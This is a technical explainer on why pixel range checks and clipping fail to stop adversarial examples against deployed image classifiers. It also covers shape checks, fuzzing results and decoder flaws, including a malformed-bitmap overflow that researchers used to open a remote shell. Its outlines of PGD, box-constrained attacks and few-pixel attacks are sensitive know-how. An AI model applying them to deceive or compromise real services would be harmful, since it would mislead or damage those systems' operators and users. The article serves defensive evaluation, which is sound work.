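# Input validation for deployed vision models: what range checks and clipping stop, and what they do not

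## How an image reaches a vision model and what can be checked

Input validation means testing data before a program acts on it, and rejecting or repairing whatever breaks the program's rules. A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns an answer such as "stop sign" or "oak leaf". It needs input validation because it accepts only a block of numbers of a particular shape, while users upload many kinds of files. Two of the measures that need the least computation apply to pixel values. A range check rejects an image if any value lies outside the valid range, which is 0 to 255 for ordinary stored images and 0 to 1 after scaling. Clipping replaces each value outside that range with the nearest bound and leaves the others unchanged.

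Neural networks can also fail in a way that form fields do not, because someone can change a model's answer from right to wrong by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and its use against a deployed model an evasion attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes early attacks on spam filters from 2004 and dates the method that matters most for images to 2013. That method uses the model's gradient, which shows how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each pixel value would move the model's output.

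An engineer may hope that an existing range check and clipping also stop some adversarial examples. How reasonable that hope is depends on which numbers represent the image at each stage between the file and the prediction.

### From the file to the prediction

Suppose a phone uploads a 3-megabyte JPEG photograph to a service that identifies plants. At first the service has only a string of bytes. It can check the file size and the opening bytes that mark the format, and it can read the width, height and number of colour channels from the header. If the header gives 4,032 by 3,024 pixels and three channels, the decoded image will have about 36.6 million values and take up about 37 megabytes at one byte each. The service should calculate this size before decoding the image, because a small compressed file can unpack into an enormous image, so a limit on file size alone does not limit memory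 use. The service cannot apply clipping at this stage because there are no pixel values yet.

Decoding turns the bytes into an array of height by width by channels. The software can then compare the array's actual shape with what the model needs. Most classifiers take three channels, but a greyscale scan has one and a PNG with transparency has four. The software can also check the data type, which determines whether range and finiteness checks can reject anything. An ordinary photograph decodes into unsigned 8-bit integers, which can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. If a service accepts only ordinary image files, every input therefore passes a range check at this point, and clipping to 0 and 255 changes nothing. Every input also passes a finiteness check, which rejects infinity and NaN ("not a number"), because the type cannot represent those values.

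Some medical and scientific images store each value as a 16-bit or floating-point number, and some services accept arrays of numbers that the client has already decoded from an image. A client can then send 300, −40 or NaN, by mistake or on purpose. Range and finiteness checks catch such values.

The plant classifier in this example takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the software next shrinks the photograph, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones. Some common methods, including bicubic interpolation, use a few negative weights to keep edges sharp. Next to a hard edge, the result can then overshoot to 262 or fall to −5. Clipping is appropriate here because it corrects a small side effect of the arithmetic, and image libraries routinely do it when they round the result back to 8 bits. The output is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 new values, which no check before the resizing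 has tested.

Scaling divides each value by 255 and stores it as a floating-point number between 0 and 1. A range check after this step catches, for example, an array that somebody forgot to divide. Rejecting the array produces an error that someone can investigate, but if the check clips the values to 1 instead, almost the whole photograph turns white and the model still returns a label for it.

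The last step before the model is normalisation, which subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by a measure of spread. Many models use constants computed from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs; for the red channel they are 0.485 and 0.229. Red values between 0 and 1 then become values between −2.12 and 2.25, and the ranges for green and blue differ slightly. A check for 0 to 1 placed after this step will reject almost every real photograph. Clipping to 0 and 1 there raises no error, but it merges all red values below 0.485 into one value and all those above 0.714 into another. Range checks and clipping with the usual bounds therefore have to come before normalisation. A finiteness check is still useful after normalisation, directly before the model.

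### Well-formed and still wrong

All these checks test whether an input has the format the software expects. They catch malformed inputs, such as an array with the wrong shape, a corrupt file, or a value that is not a number. Malformed inputs can crash a decoder or worse, so the checks are worth running for that reason alone.

An adversarial example has the right number of channels, the right type, and finite values inside the valid range. The attacker can save it as a PNG and upload it like any other image. A pixel value of 117 in the original might be 121 in the altered image, and both values are ordinary. Whether the image is adversarial depends on how the label this particular model gives it compares with the label a person would give it, but a range check tests only the array of pixel values.

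To discuss such changes precisely, write *x* for the original image as a list of *n* pixel values, *x′* for the altered one, and *δ* = *x′* − *x* for the difference, the perturbation. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

- the maximum per pixel value, ‖*δ*‖∞ = max |*δᵢ*|, which is the largest change to any single value;
- the Euclidean length, ‖*δ*‖₂ = √(*δ₁*² + … + *δₙ*²), which adds up the changes over the whole image.

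The size of a change to an image can be measured by the largest change to any single value or by the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the two measures can rank the same changes differently. In a 224-by-224 color image with values scaled to 0 to 1, shifting every value by 8 of 255 levels gives a maximum change of about 0.031 and a Euclidean length of about 12.2. Turning one black pixel white instead changes three values from 0 to 1, which gives a maximum change of 1 but a Euclidean length of only about 1.7. Robustness under one measure may therefore imply little about robustness under the other, so readers should first check which measure an experiment uses.

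The perturbation budget, usually written *ε* (epsilon), is the most an attacker may change each pixel value. Experiments often use a budget of 8/255. When researchers limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, the budget applies to the whole image.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the attack that turns up most often in tests of defences. In outline it runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
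2. Compute the gradient with respect to all pixel values.
3. Move the pixel values a small step in the direction that favours a wrong answer.
4. Return to the permitted set: bring back any value that is now more than *ε* from the original or outside the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

The method is named for the projection in step 4. The version above uses the maximum measure, but Vassilev and colleagues note that the method also works with the Euclidean measure. The attacker enforces the valid range in every round, so the finished image passes a range check.

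### What the attacker knows

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption but defend it as a way to test a model against the worst case. The assumption may be less restrictive than it sounds. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures, notes that organisations often build on open-source model architectures, and that an attacker who knows the architecture can make a more realistic substitute model. The attacker can then run a white-box attack on the substitute and try the resulting image on the real model, where it frequently works too.

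In a query attack, an attacker with no inside knowledge sends images to the service and uses each answer to adjust the next image. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from them; if it returns only a label, the attacker can still search along the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need under 1,000 queries, whereas OWASP's *Input threats*, part of an AI security guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, gives thousands for an attacker who knows nothing about the model. The number of queries determines how long a rate limit delays the attack. OWASP calculates that 10,000 queries take about 167 hours at one query a minute; at the same rate, 1,000 queries take less than 17 hours. MITRE adds that query limits may have no effect on an attack carried out on an offline copy of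 the model.

Attacks also differ in whether they take the defence into account. In an oblivious attack, the attacker computes a perturbation against the model alone and hopes that it survives the service's preprocessing. An adaptive attack targets the whole system, including the preprocessing. Even a white-box attacker can be oblivious, for example by computing gradients for the network alone when the service compresses every image before classifying it. Testing against such an attack can make the compression look far more effective than it is. Researchers have often made this mistake, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. MITRE suggests running parts of the processing in the cloud to keep the preprocessing methods from attackers, which may delay an adaptive attack, though it would be unwise to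 rely on the methods staying secret.

### What the guidance recommends

Engineers ask whether range checks stop evasion partly because they find input validation on official-looking lists of defences. In OWASP's *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (2023), a draft, the entry on input manipulation recommends input validation alongside adversarial training and describes it as "checking the input data for anomalies, such as unexpected values or patterns". The entry's example is a picture of a cat with small, carefully computed perturbations, which a model classifies as a dog. Every value in that picture may be within the expected range, so only the check for unexpected patterns could cover it. Such a check requires a detector for adversarial examples, which Vassilev and colleagues report is as difficult to build as a defence. OWASP's *Input threats* makes a more useful distinction by listing the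 handling of anomalous inputs and the handling of evasion inputs as separate controls.

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues name three classes of mitigation that have proven resilient against evasion. In adversarial training, developers train the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Randomized smoothing returns the most likely prediction under random noise, and formal verification proves properties of the network's output. All three concern the model or the way it produces its prediction, and they reduce accuracy, increase computing time or do both. The list does not include validation of pixel values.

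The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* includes a mitigation called input restoration, which covers transformations such as denoising, compression or feature squeezing that aim to weaken a perturbation before the image reaches the model. Researchers usually call these preprocessing defences. MITRE does not name clipping among them. It adds the condition that developers evaluate such methods "against adaptive adversaries that account for the preprocessing operation". A method's inclusion in the catalogue does not prove that it passes that test. Under model hardening, for instance, MITRE still lists defensive distillation, a training technique from the mid-2010s, although Vassilev and colleagues record that a well-known white-box attack was effective against it.

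## Why clipping keeps a perturbation that lies within the allowed range

Clipping handles each pixel value separately. For values scaled to 0 to 1, the rule is

clip(*v*) = min(max(*v*, 0), 1).

If *v* lies between 0 and 1, max(*v*, 0) and min(*v*, 1) both equal *v*. Clipping therefore leaves an image unchanged when all its values lie in that range, and the model gives the same answer as it would without clipping. A range check also accepts the image.

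To use this, an attacker searches only among images that respect both the budget and the valid range, as PGD does in step 4 of the procedure in the previous section. Each value can then lie anywhere from max(*xᵢ* − *ε*, 0) to min(*xᵢ* + *ε*, 1). This interval always contains the original value and is at least *ε* wide, because a value at one end of the range can still move away from that end. Every image in this set passes the range check and is unchanged by clipping, whatever the model, the attack algorithm or the budget. This does not prove that any image in the set fools the model, but experiments show that some do for ordinary networks.

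Clipping alters a perturbation that pushes pixel values outside the allowed range. But the original values were inside the range, so moving a value back to the bound also moves it closer to the original, and the clipped image stays within the perturbation budget. An attacker who knows the model can clip the image, check that the model still gets it wrong, and then upload it.

### The numbers for a budget of 8 levels

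The table shows what clipping does to single values on the 0-to-255 scale when an attacker changes each by 8 levels.

| Original value | Change | Sum | After clipping | Change that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +8 | 128 | 128 | +8 |
| 250 | +8 | 258 | 255 | +5 |
| 250 | −8 | 242 | 242 | −8 |
| 255 | +8 | 263 | 255 | 0 |
| 3 | −8 | −5 | 0 | −3 |

Suppose that pixel values are spread evenly over 0 to 255 and that the attacker raises or lowers each one at random by 8 levels. Clipping reduces an upward change only at the eight values from 248 to 255, where it removes 1 to 8 levels respectively, or 36 in total. Averaged over all 256 values, the loss is 0.14 of a level, or about 1.8% of the change. Downward changes lose the same amount at the dark end. For a budget of *k* whole levels, the average fraction lost is (*k* + 1)/512, which is 0.4% for a budget of one level and 3.3% for 16.

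Clipping removes more of a perturbation in images with many pixel values at the ends of the range, such as scanned text. When a pixel value is exactly 0 or 255, clipping removes the half of random changes that would push it out of the range and leaves the other half unchanged.

Photographs are closer to the even spread. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) calculated how much room the valid range leaves an attacker in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. For each image they multiplied together the widths of all 3,072 intervals, using a budget of 8/255. The typical product was 2⁸⁴ times smaller than it would have been without the valid range, a factor of about 2 followed by 25 zeros. Spread over 3,072 values, that reduction makes the typical interval only 1.9% narrower, very close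 to the 1.8% calculated above.

### How small changes add up

A change of 8 levels in one value is hardly worth an attacker's trouble. The reason that the whole perturbation matters is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total:

*s* = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *wₙxₙ*.

To raise the score *s*, the attacker adds *ε* to each value with a positive weight and subtracts *ε* from each value with a negative weight. Each of these changes raises *s*, and the total increase is *ε*(|*w₁*| + … + |*wₙ*|).

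The plant classifier from the previous section has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Changing a single value from black to white then moves the score by at most 0.001, but changing every value by 8/255 in the right direction moves the score by 0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.72. If clipping removes 1.8% of that change, about 4.64 remains.

Random changes of 8 levels mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.012, far less than 4.64. If the weights have random signs and the pixel values are spread evenly, the unaltered image typically has a score of only about 0.22. Scores from a real classifier on real photographs will usually be larger, because the weights are trained and neighbouring pixels resemble each other, but 4.64 is about 21 times 0.22.

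*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) made this argument well known. As the number of inputs grows, the shift in the score can grow in proportion, while the largest change to any one value stays the same. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the Euclidean version, in which a small perturbation is enough if the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives the exact smallest change that reaches the boundary of a linear classifier. If size is measured by the largest change to any one value, this is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the example that is 0.22/150.5, or about 0.4 of a pixel level. An attacker who can only use whole levels could instead change about four values in ten by one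 level each.

Deep networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far the linear classifier example applies to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight line from an image to its adversarial version crosses more linear pieces of the network than a line in a random direction does. That contradicts the assumption that the network behaves linearly around each image. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the same kind of line for 1,000 test images from each of two datasets. They found that the network's raw score for the attacker's target label rose almost in proportion to the distance along the line, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because many short linear pieces can together form a roughly straight line. The linear classifier is best taken as an illustration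 of how tiny changes accumulate, and the case against clipping does not depend on it.

A method derived from the linear picture works on a deep network. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, computed the gradient once for each image and moved every pixel value by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign. They tested this on the Inception v3 network with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A budget of only 2 levels halved the share of images for which the network's first choice was correct. By the formula above, clipping would remove about 0.6% of a perturbation of that size.

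Carlini and Wagner made the same network misclassify images with a still smaller change, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit turns 0 into 1 and 255 into 254, so every value stays within the allowed range and clipping removes nothing.

### Attacks with the range built in

The researchers who first reported adversarial images already required the altered image to stay between 0 and 1. Mathematicians call this a box constraint, because the permitted images form a box with one side per pixel value. Carlini and Wagner express the attack as a search for the perturbation *δ* that makes

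‖*δ*‖ + *c* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)

as small as possible, subject to *x* + *δ* staying in the box. The function *f* falls to zero or below exactly when the model returns the label the attacker wants, and the constant *c* sets how much the label counts against the size of the change. Many optimisation methods cannot handle a box constraint directly, so Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of building it in.

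In projected gradient descent, the attacker takes an ordinary gradient descent step and then clips every value to the allowed range. This can work badly with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because clipping changes the starting point of the next step and the momentum does not account for that change.

Clipped gradient descent lets the pixel values vary freely and puts the clipping inside the function. The attacker minimises *f*(clip(*x* + *δ*)), which treats the service's own clipping as the first layer of the model. The method can stall if a value drifts far above 1, because small changes to that value then have no effect after clipping. Its gradient is zero, so the optimiser has no signal to bring it back.

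For the third method, a change of variables, the attacker writes each pixel value as

*x′ᵢ* = ½(tanh(*wᵢ*) + 1)

and searches over *wᵢ* (here a free variable, no longer a weight). The function tanh lies between −1 and 1 for any input, so *x′ᵢ* lies between 0 and 1 whatever the optimiser does. The gradient fades towards the ends of the range but does not drop abruptly to zero.

Carlini and Wagner tried all three methods on 1,000 random cases from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each with a randomly chosen wrong digit as the target. With the best of their functions *f*, every method succeeded in 100% of cases. The average Euclidean length of the perturbation was 3.41 for projected descent, 3.47 for the change of variables and 4.11 for clipped descent, so an attacker using clipped descent needs a perturbation about 20% longer than one using projected descent. The choice of *f* mattered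 far more, since with one of the weaker functions the three methods succeeded in only 44% to 74% of cases. They rounded the results to whole pixel levels before counting successes.

Ding and colleagues tested how much the valid range helps the defender by running PGD twice against the same adversarially trained models, once with the range enforced and once with the attacker free to leave it. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still labels correctly under attack. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. They repeated the test on versions of both datasets in which every pixel value was pushed to 0 or 1.

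| Images | Robust accuracy, range enforced | Robust accuracy, range ignored |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 43.2% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10, every value 0 or 1 | 79.7% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, original | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, every value 0 or 1 | 98.1% | 96.1% |

For ordinary photographs, restricting the attacker to the valid range helped the model by 0.2 percentage points. In the second row's images, every value sits at an end of the range, so the restriction halves the interval of values the attacker can choose from, yet removing it changed the result by only 0.3 points. Ding and colleagues used this evidence to reject their earlier suspicion that such images are easier to defend because the attacker has less room. They cite earlier findings that adversarial examples lie along certain directions rather than in small scattered pockets, which would mean that the total volume of permitted images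 matters little. The test covers only models trained to resist attack, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary ones.

### When clipping does hurt an attack

Clipping can ruin a perturbation that concentrates large changes in a few pixels. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) adapted the DeepFool attack to change as few pixels as possible and ran it on VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet. The attack changed the predicted label for almost 100% of images and altered on average 0.037% of the pixels, which would be about 19 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Many of the new values lay far outside the valid range of 0 to 255, and clipping them to that range reduced the success rate to 13%. Clipping inside each round of the attack did not improve the result.

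Clipping stopped this attack because the attack ignored the allowed range. An attacker can repair it by keeping every value within the range, so this result alone does not show that clipping is a strong defence against few-pixel attacks. Suppose that a linear score has to rise by 1.2, that the three largest weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and that all pixel values are 0.5. Without a range limit, the smallest change that works raises the first value to 1.7. Clipping brings that value back to 1, so the score rises by only 0.5. An attacker who respects the range raises the first two values to 1, which adds 0.5 and 0.45 to the score. Raising the third value by about 0.31 adds the remaining 0.25. This attack changes three values instead of one, and clipping leaves it unchanged because all three are within the range.

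SparseFool keeps each value within its bounds as it builds the perturbation. In each round, it approximates the boundary between two labels by a flat surface and changes one value at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. When a value reaches its bound, the method moves to the next. If the label has not changed when the image reaches the flat surface, the method computes a new approximation and repeats the process. On VGG-16, the success rate was 100%, changing 0.18% of the pixels, or about 90 in a 224 by 224 image. The success rate was also 100% on three other ImageNet networks, with between 0.14% and 0.29% of the pixels changed.

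To check that the choice of pixels mattered, Modas and colleagues replaced the same number of values at random with 0 or 255, which fooled VGG-16 only 18.2% of the time. They also restricted each changed value to a narrow band around its original. In that test, on 100 ImageNet images and a different network, the attack still succeeded every time, and widening the band beyond about 25 levels on either side hardly reduced the number of pixels it needed. Keeping values in the valid range therefore means a few-pixel attack must change roughly five times as many pixels, but it does not prevent the attack. For perturbations spread over the whole image, they expect clipping to have only a minor effect, which is consistent with the 1.8% above.

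Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, found the same problem in the way researchers test models. They studied a third measure of size, the sum of the absolute changes, which also favours changing few values. Their budget for CIFAR-10 was 12, enough to turn twelve values from black to white. Every value must also stay within the allowed range, so none can move by more than 1, and the set of permitted images has a rather different shape from the one the budget alone describes.

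Earlier attacks first pulled the perturbation back to the budget and then clipped the result to the allowed range. Consider an image with only two values, 0.9 and 0.5, and a budget of 0.6. A gradient step changes them to 1.9 and 0.9, so the changes are 1.0 and 0.4. The nearest point within the budget keeps a change of 0.6 in the first value and none in the second. Clipping then lowers the first value from 1.5 to 1, which leaves a total change of only 0.1. The nearest point that meets both limits is 1 and 0.9, which uses 0.5 of the budget. The two-step procedure always produces a valid image, but it makes part of the permitted set unreachable. Croce and Hein prove that calculating the nearest point under both limits exactly takes essentially no longer than the two-step procedure.

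The valid range also changes the best direction for a step. The steepest step would otherwise put the whole budget of 12 on one value, which is impossible in a real image. The attacker instead moves the most influential values to the limit of the range, one by one. A value has on average half the range left to move, so the step changes roughly two values for every unit of budget. Croce and Hein calculate that the average number of values changed is somewhat higher, which means more than 24 for a budget of 12.

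With these corrections, some published defences looked weaker. Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 46.8% for one model whose developers had reported 54.0%, and 46.5% for a related model reported at 53.0%. Handling the range correctly accounts for only part of these drops, because the new test also adapts its step size and combines several attacks. But when Croce and Hein changed only the projection, the exact version gave a stronger attack in almost every comparison. Some of the robustness in the earlier reports therefore came from test attacks that mishandled clipping, a mistake that a real attacker could avoid.

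The same correction exists for random noise. Researchers who test a model with noise of a set Euclidean length usually add the noise and then clip, which leaves less noise than they intended. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, solve for the factor *η* that gives the right length after clipping:

‖clip(*x* + *ηδ*) − *x*‖ = *ε*.

If noise with an intended length of 0.3 raises the two earlier values, 0.9 and 0.5, equally, ordinary scaling adds 0.21 to each. Clipping stops the first at 1, which reduces the length to 0.23. If the second value rises by about 0.28 instead, the length after clipping is 0.3. For a full image, Rauber and Bethge sort the values by the factor at which each one hits its bound, then find *η* in a single pass.

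Their method covers the Euclidean measure and the sum of changes, but not the maximum. Under the maximum measure, the attacker cannot make up for clipping at a very bright or very dark pixel by changing other values more, because those values already use their full budget. In photographs, the resulting loss is the figure of just under 2% calculated earlier.

### Why the defender cannot clip as tightly as the attacker

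Attackers routinely clip to a much smaller interval than 0 to 255. After every step, Kurakin and colleagues apply

min(255, *X* + *ε*, max(0, *X* − *ε*, *X′*)),

where *X* is a pixel value of the original image and *X′* the current altered value. For an original value of 120 and a budget of 8, this keeps the altered value between 112 and 128. If the service could clip to a band of one level around the original, it would remove seven eighths of such a change.

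However, the formula needs *X*, and the service receives only *X′*. Clipping to a band around the uploaded value changes nothing, because the band is centred on that value. A service that holds a trusted copy of the original can classify the copy and ignore the upload, but usually the attacker took the photograph and nobody else has seen the unaltered version. The service could try to estimate the original from the upload, for example by smoothing the image, but that is a preprocessing defence, and the estimate can be wrong in ways an attacker can exploit.

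The defender can narrow the range for all images. Suppose the service clips everything to the range 32 to 223. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 75% of an 8-level perturbation survives, compared with 98% for the full range. But the 33 darkest levels of every photograph become a single shade, and so do the 33 lightest. To remove half of the perturbation, the service has to halve the range, clipping to 64 to 191, which also removes half of the photograph's shades. In the linear example, the score would still shift by about 2.3, ten times its typical size. Clipping acts only on the pixel values and does not limit how strongly the model responds to them. Some methods backed by a proof clip values inside the network instead.

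An experiment by Ding and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a narrower clip would lose, although they used a different transformation. They pulled the pixel values of CIFAR-10 towards mid-grey, so that 0.75 became 0.625 while 0 and 1 stayed the same, and trained new networks on the result. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell only from 95.0% to 93.8%. But the adversarially trained networks became easier to attack, and their robust accuracy fell from 43.2% to 33.0%, probably because the differences between most pixels had shrunk while the attacker could still change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. The transformation is also gentler than clipping because it doesn't merge any shades. A service that puts a narrower clip in front of an existing model without retraining it should expect to lose more than 1.2 points of accuracy.

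Pushing every value to 0 or 1 had the opposite effect, raising robust accuracy under adversarial training to 79.7%, but it caused a larger drop in accuracy under ordinary training, from 95.0% to 80.3%. In this experiment the attacker altered the images after the conversion, so the result doesn't show that converting uploads to pure black and white in each colour channel would protect a live service. Someone who attacks a live service alters the photograph before the conversion, and can push a value of 126 across the midpoint by adding two levels.

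## Vulnerability records and fuzzing: what shape and size checks prevent

Checks on an image's shape and size can prevent crashes, exhausted memory and sometimes the takeover of a server, but like clipping, they do not stop adversarial examples. Public records describe many failures that these checks can prevent. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each reported security flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2026-22773, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details like a severity score.

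### A survey of 3,049 flaws

In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected flaws from five open-source projects up to January 2023. Four are frameworks for building and running neural networks (TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras and Caffe), and the fifth, OpenCV, is a computer vision library that many applications use to read image files.

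The researchers started from 443 official CVE records. They then searched the projects' development histories for words such as "crash", "overflow" and "validation", and kept only accepted changes that included a fix. Two researchers read each candidate's code and discussion and labelled it independently. Their agreement was 0.895 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion.

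This gave 3,049 flaws. Lai and colleagues class some of them as specific to deep learning, for instance because they involve a tensor. A tensor is an array with any number of dimensions, such as the 224 by 224 by 3 block of numbers that the plant classifier receives. Improper validation of tensor properties (size, number of dimensions, shape, values or data type) accounts for 68.95% of the flaws specific to deep learning, and improper validation of an algorithm's parameters, such as the size of a filter, for another 28.03%.

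The 68.95% figure is not a share of all 3,049 flaws. Lai and colleagues also report that improper validation of algorithm parameters makes up 9.65% of the whole sample. If both percentages count the same cases, about a third of the sample is specific to deep learning, and tensor properties account for roughly 24% of the total.

Lai and colleagues also sorted the flaws specific to deep learning into conventional categories. Division by zero, which can happen when software divides by the length of an empty dimension, accounts for 19.3% of the flaws. Reading or writing outside an array accounts for 11.2%. In another 9.9%, an input can trigger an internal check that stops the program.

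The sample probably overstates the role of validation somewhat. The search terms included "validation" and "shape check", so fixes described in those words were more likely to be included. TensorFlow also supplied 2,154 of the 3,049 flaws and was the only one of the five projects to publish its own security advisories. NVD held 407 records for TensorFlow and one for PyTorch, a gap that probably reflects record-keeping more than code quality.

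Lai and colleagues conclude that proper validation could neutralise about 97% of the flaws specific to deep learning. This follows almost by definition, since they had already labelled those flaws as validation failures. Most of the missing checks also belong inside the frameworks, where each operation has its own rules about which shapes are compatible. A developer who runs a plant classifier gets these checks by installing framework updates.

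### Searching for crashes automatically

Vulnerability records cover only flaws that have been found and reported. Fuzzing can find more by running a program on large numbers of unusual inputs and noting which ones crash it. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes a fuzzer for TensorFlow and PyTorch that targets kernels, the compiled functions that each carry out a single operation, such as a convolution. Developers usually write kernels in C or C++ for speed, and these languages do not stop a program from writing outside an array.

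1. It finds the kernels in the framework's source code and wraps each one in test code.
2. It runs the tests that the framework's developers wrote, which call the kernels with sensible arguments.
3. When a test reaches a kernel, it calls that kernel repeatedly with altered arguments of the correct type. These include tensors with dimensions of random length (some of them zero), tensors with up to 15 dimensions, and very large positive or negative values.
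4. After a crash, it records the arguments and starts the test again.
5. It writes a short Python program that passes the same arguments through the framework's public functions, to test whether the crash is reachable from there.

Fuzzers work better with inputs of the correct type because random bytes mostly fail the first type check and never reach the code beyond it. On 308 TensorFlow kernels, IvySyn found a median of 71 crashes. Atheris, a fuzzer from Google, found 35 with its ordinary method and 59 when Christou and colleagues gave it type information.

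Across all their experiments, Christou and colleagues fuzzed 1,159 kernels and found crashes in 184. For 135 of these, the tool produced a working Python program. The developers of the two frameworks confirmed and fixed 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities, which led to 39 CVE identifiers. Random dimension sizes triggered 21 of the 39 and empty shapes another 3, so shape accounted for about six in ten. The method makes this result more likely, because Christou and colleagues chose their alterations after studying about 240 earlier TensorFlow vulnerabilities, and they acknowledge a possible bias.

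In 22 of the 39 cases, an internal TensorFlow check detected a problem and, by design, ended the process. On a shared server, this also ends every other user's request. A shape check at the entrance to a service should reject only the bad request with an error and leave the process running.

Christou and colleagues analysed 55 other, more dangerous crashes, in which a kernel accessed memory it should not have. In 28 of them the kernel followed a null pointer, which an attacker can use only to stop the program. They judged that the other 27 might help an attacker read or change the program's memory.

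It is unclear how many of these flaws an uploaded photograph could trigger. A service that resizes every upload to 224 by 224 by 3 always gives the model an input of the same shape, so an attacker can't send it a tensor with 15 dimensions. A service that accepts tensors directly from clients is much more exposed. Christou and colleagues looked for memory errors in the frameworks and did not study attacks on complete applications. They would not have counted a wrong label from a working program as a find, and they describe their work as orthogonal to research on adversarial examples.

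### Image files that break the decoder

An attacker who can only upload image files can still attack the decoder, which must interpret bytes the attacker chose. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, examined TensorFlow, Caffe, Torch and the packages these frameworks rely on, mainly by fuzzing. They list 15 flaws with CVE identifiers, all in supporting packages and 11 of them in OpenCV. Caffe alone depended on 137 such packages, most of which a developer using Caffe would never see.

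One of the OpenCV flaws concerned bitmap (BMP) files. A bitmap can contain a palette, or list of colours, and its header gives the number of colours. OpenCV reserved 1,024 bytes for the palette, enough for 256 colours at four bytes each, but it copied as many colours as the header specified. A file that specified 1,000 colours would make OpenCV write 4,000 bytes into that space and overwrite whatever lay after it, which is called a buffer overflow. Xiao and colleagues used a malformed bitmap to take control of a sample image classifier built on Caffe and open a remote shell, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine.

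Xiao and colleagues list 12 of the 15 flaws as causes of crashes or denial of service. A third kind of harm is a wrong output. Another flaw in the bitmap decoder allowed it to write outside the memory reserved for the image. They point out that an attacker might use this to overwrite the classification result, but they do not report having done so.

A check on the decoded array comes too late to prevent the palette overflow, which happens while the decoder is still reading the header. A limit on width and height would not help, since the malformed file can have ordinary dimensions. The flaw has to be fixed in the decoder. Until then, the plant service can read the opening bytes of each upload and accept only JPEG files, so that the bitmap code never runs.

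Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Summoning Demons*, proposed a filter for files that crash OpenCV. Before passing a file on, the service tries to decode it completely with the Python Image Library (PIL) and rejects it if PIL reports an error. Of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, PIL accepted only 7, a miss rate of 0.22%. The paper prints 0.0022%, apparently because it adds a percent sign to the fraction without multiplying by 100. The low rate applies to files a fuzzer happened to produce, but an attacker can test files against PIL in private and needs only one that passes.

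The image-sharing site Flickr, which used its own decoder, accepted and processed six images that crashed OpenCV. Stevens and colleagues do not say how many they submitted, so the acceptance rate is unknown. Decoders differ in which errors they tolerate and how they recover from them, so a successful trial decode shows only that the decoder used in the trial can process the file. A service that fetches images from a well-known site therefore can't assume they are safe for its own software.

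The mismatch arises because the service decodes the file with PIL and then passes the original file to OpenCV, which decodes it again. If the service passes PIL's pixel array instead, OpenCV doesn't decode the file. PIL may also have flaws, so it is sensible to run it in a separate process with few permissions, where a crash loses only one request. In the main server, it could stop the whole service.

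Stevens and colleagues also found a case that no trial decode would catch. They used a fuzzer to repeatedly alter a photograph in which OpenCV had detected a face. Because fuzzers look for crashes, the researchers added a line of code that crashed the program whenever the detector no longer found a face. After 10.1 million alterations, the fuzzer produced a correctly formatted JPEG that Google Photos displayed properly but OpenCV rendered only in part. The method worked in all five trials. The attack did not depend on what the detector had learned, because the flaw was in the decoder. PIL accepts such a file, and a partly rendered picture can still have the right shape and values from 0 to 255. Comparing the output of two decoders might reveal the difference, but every image would have to be decoded twice.

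### Decompression bombs and declared dimensions

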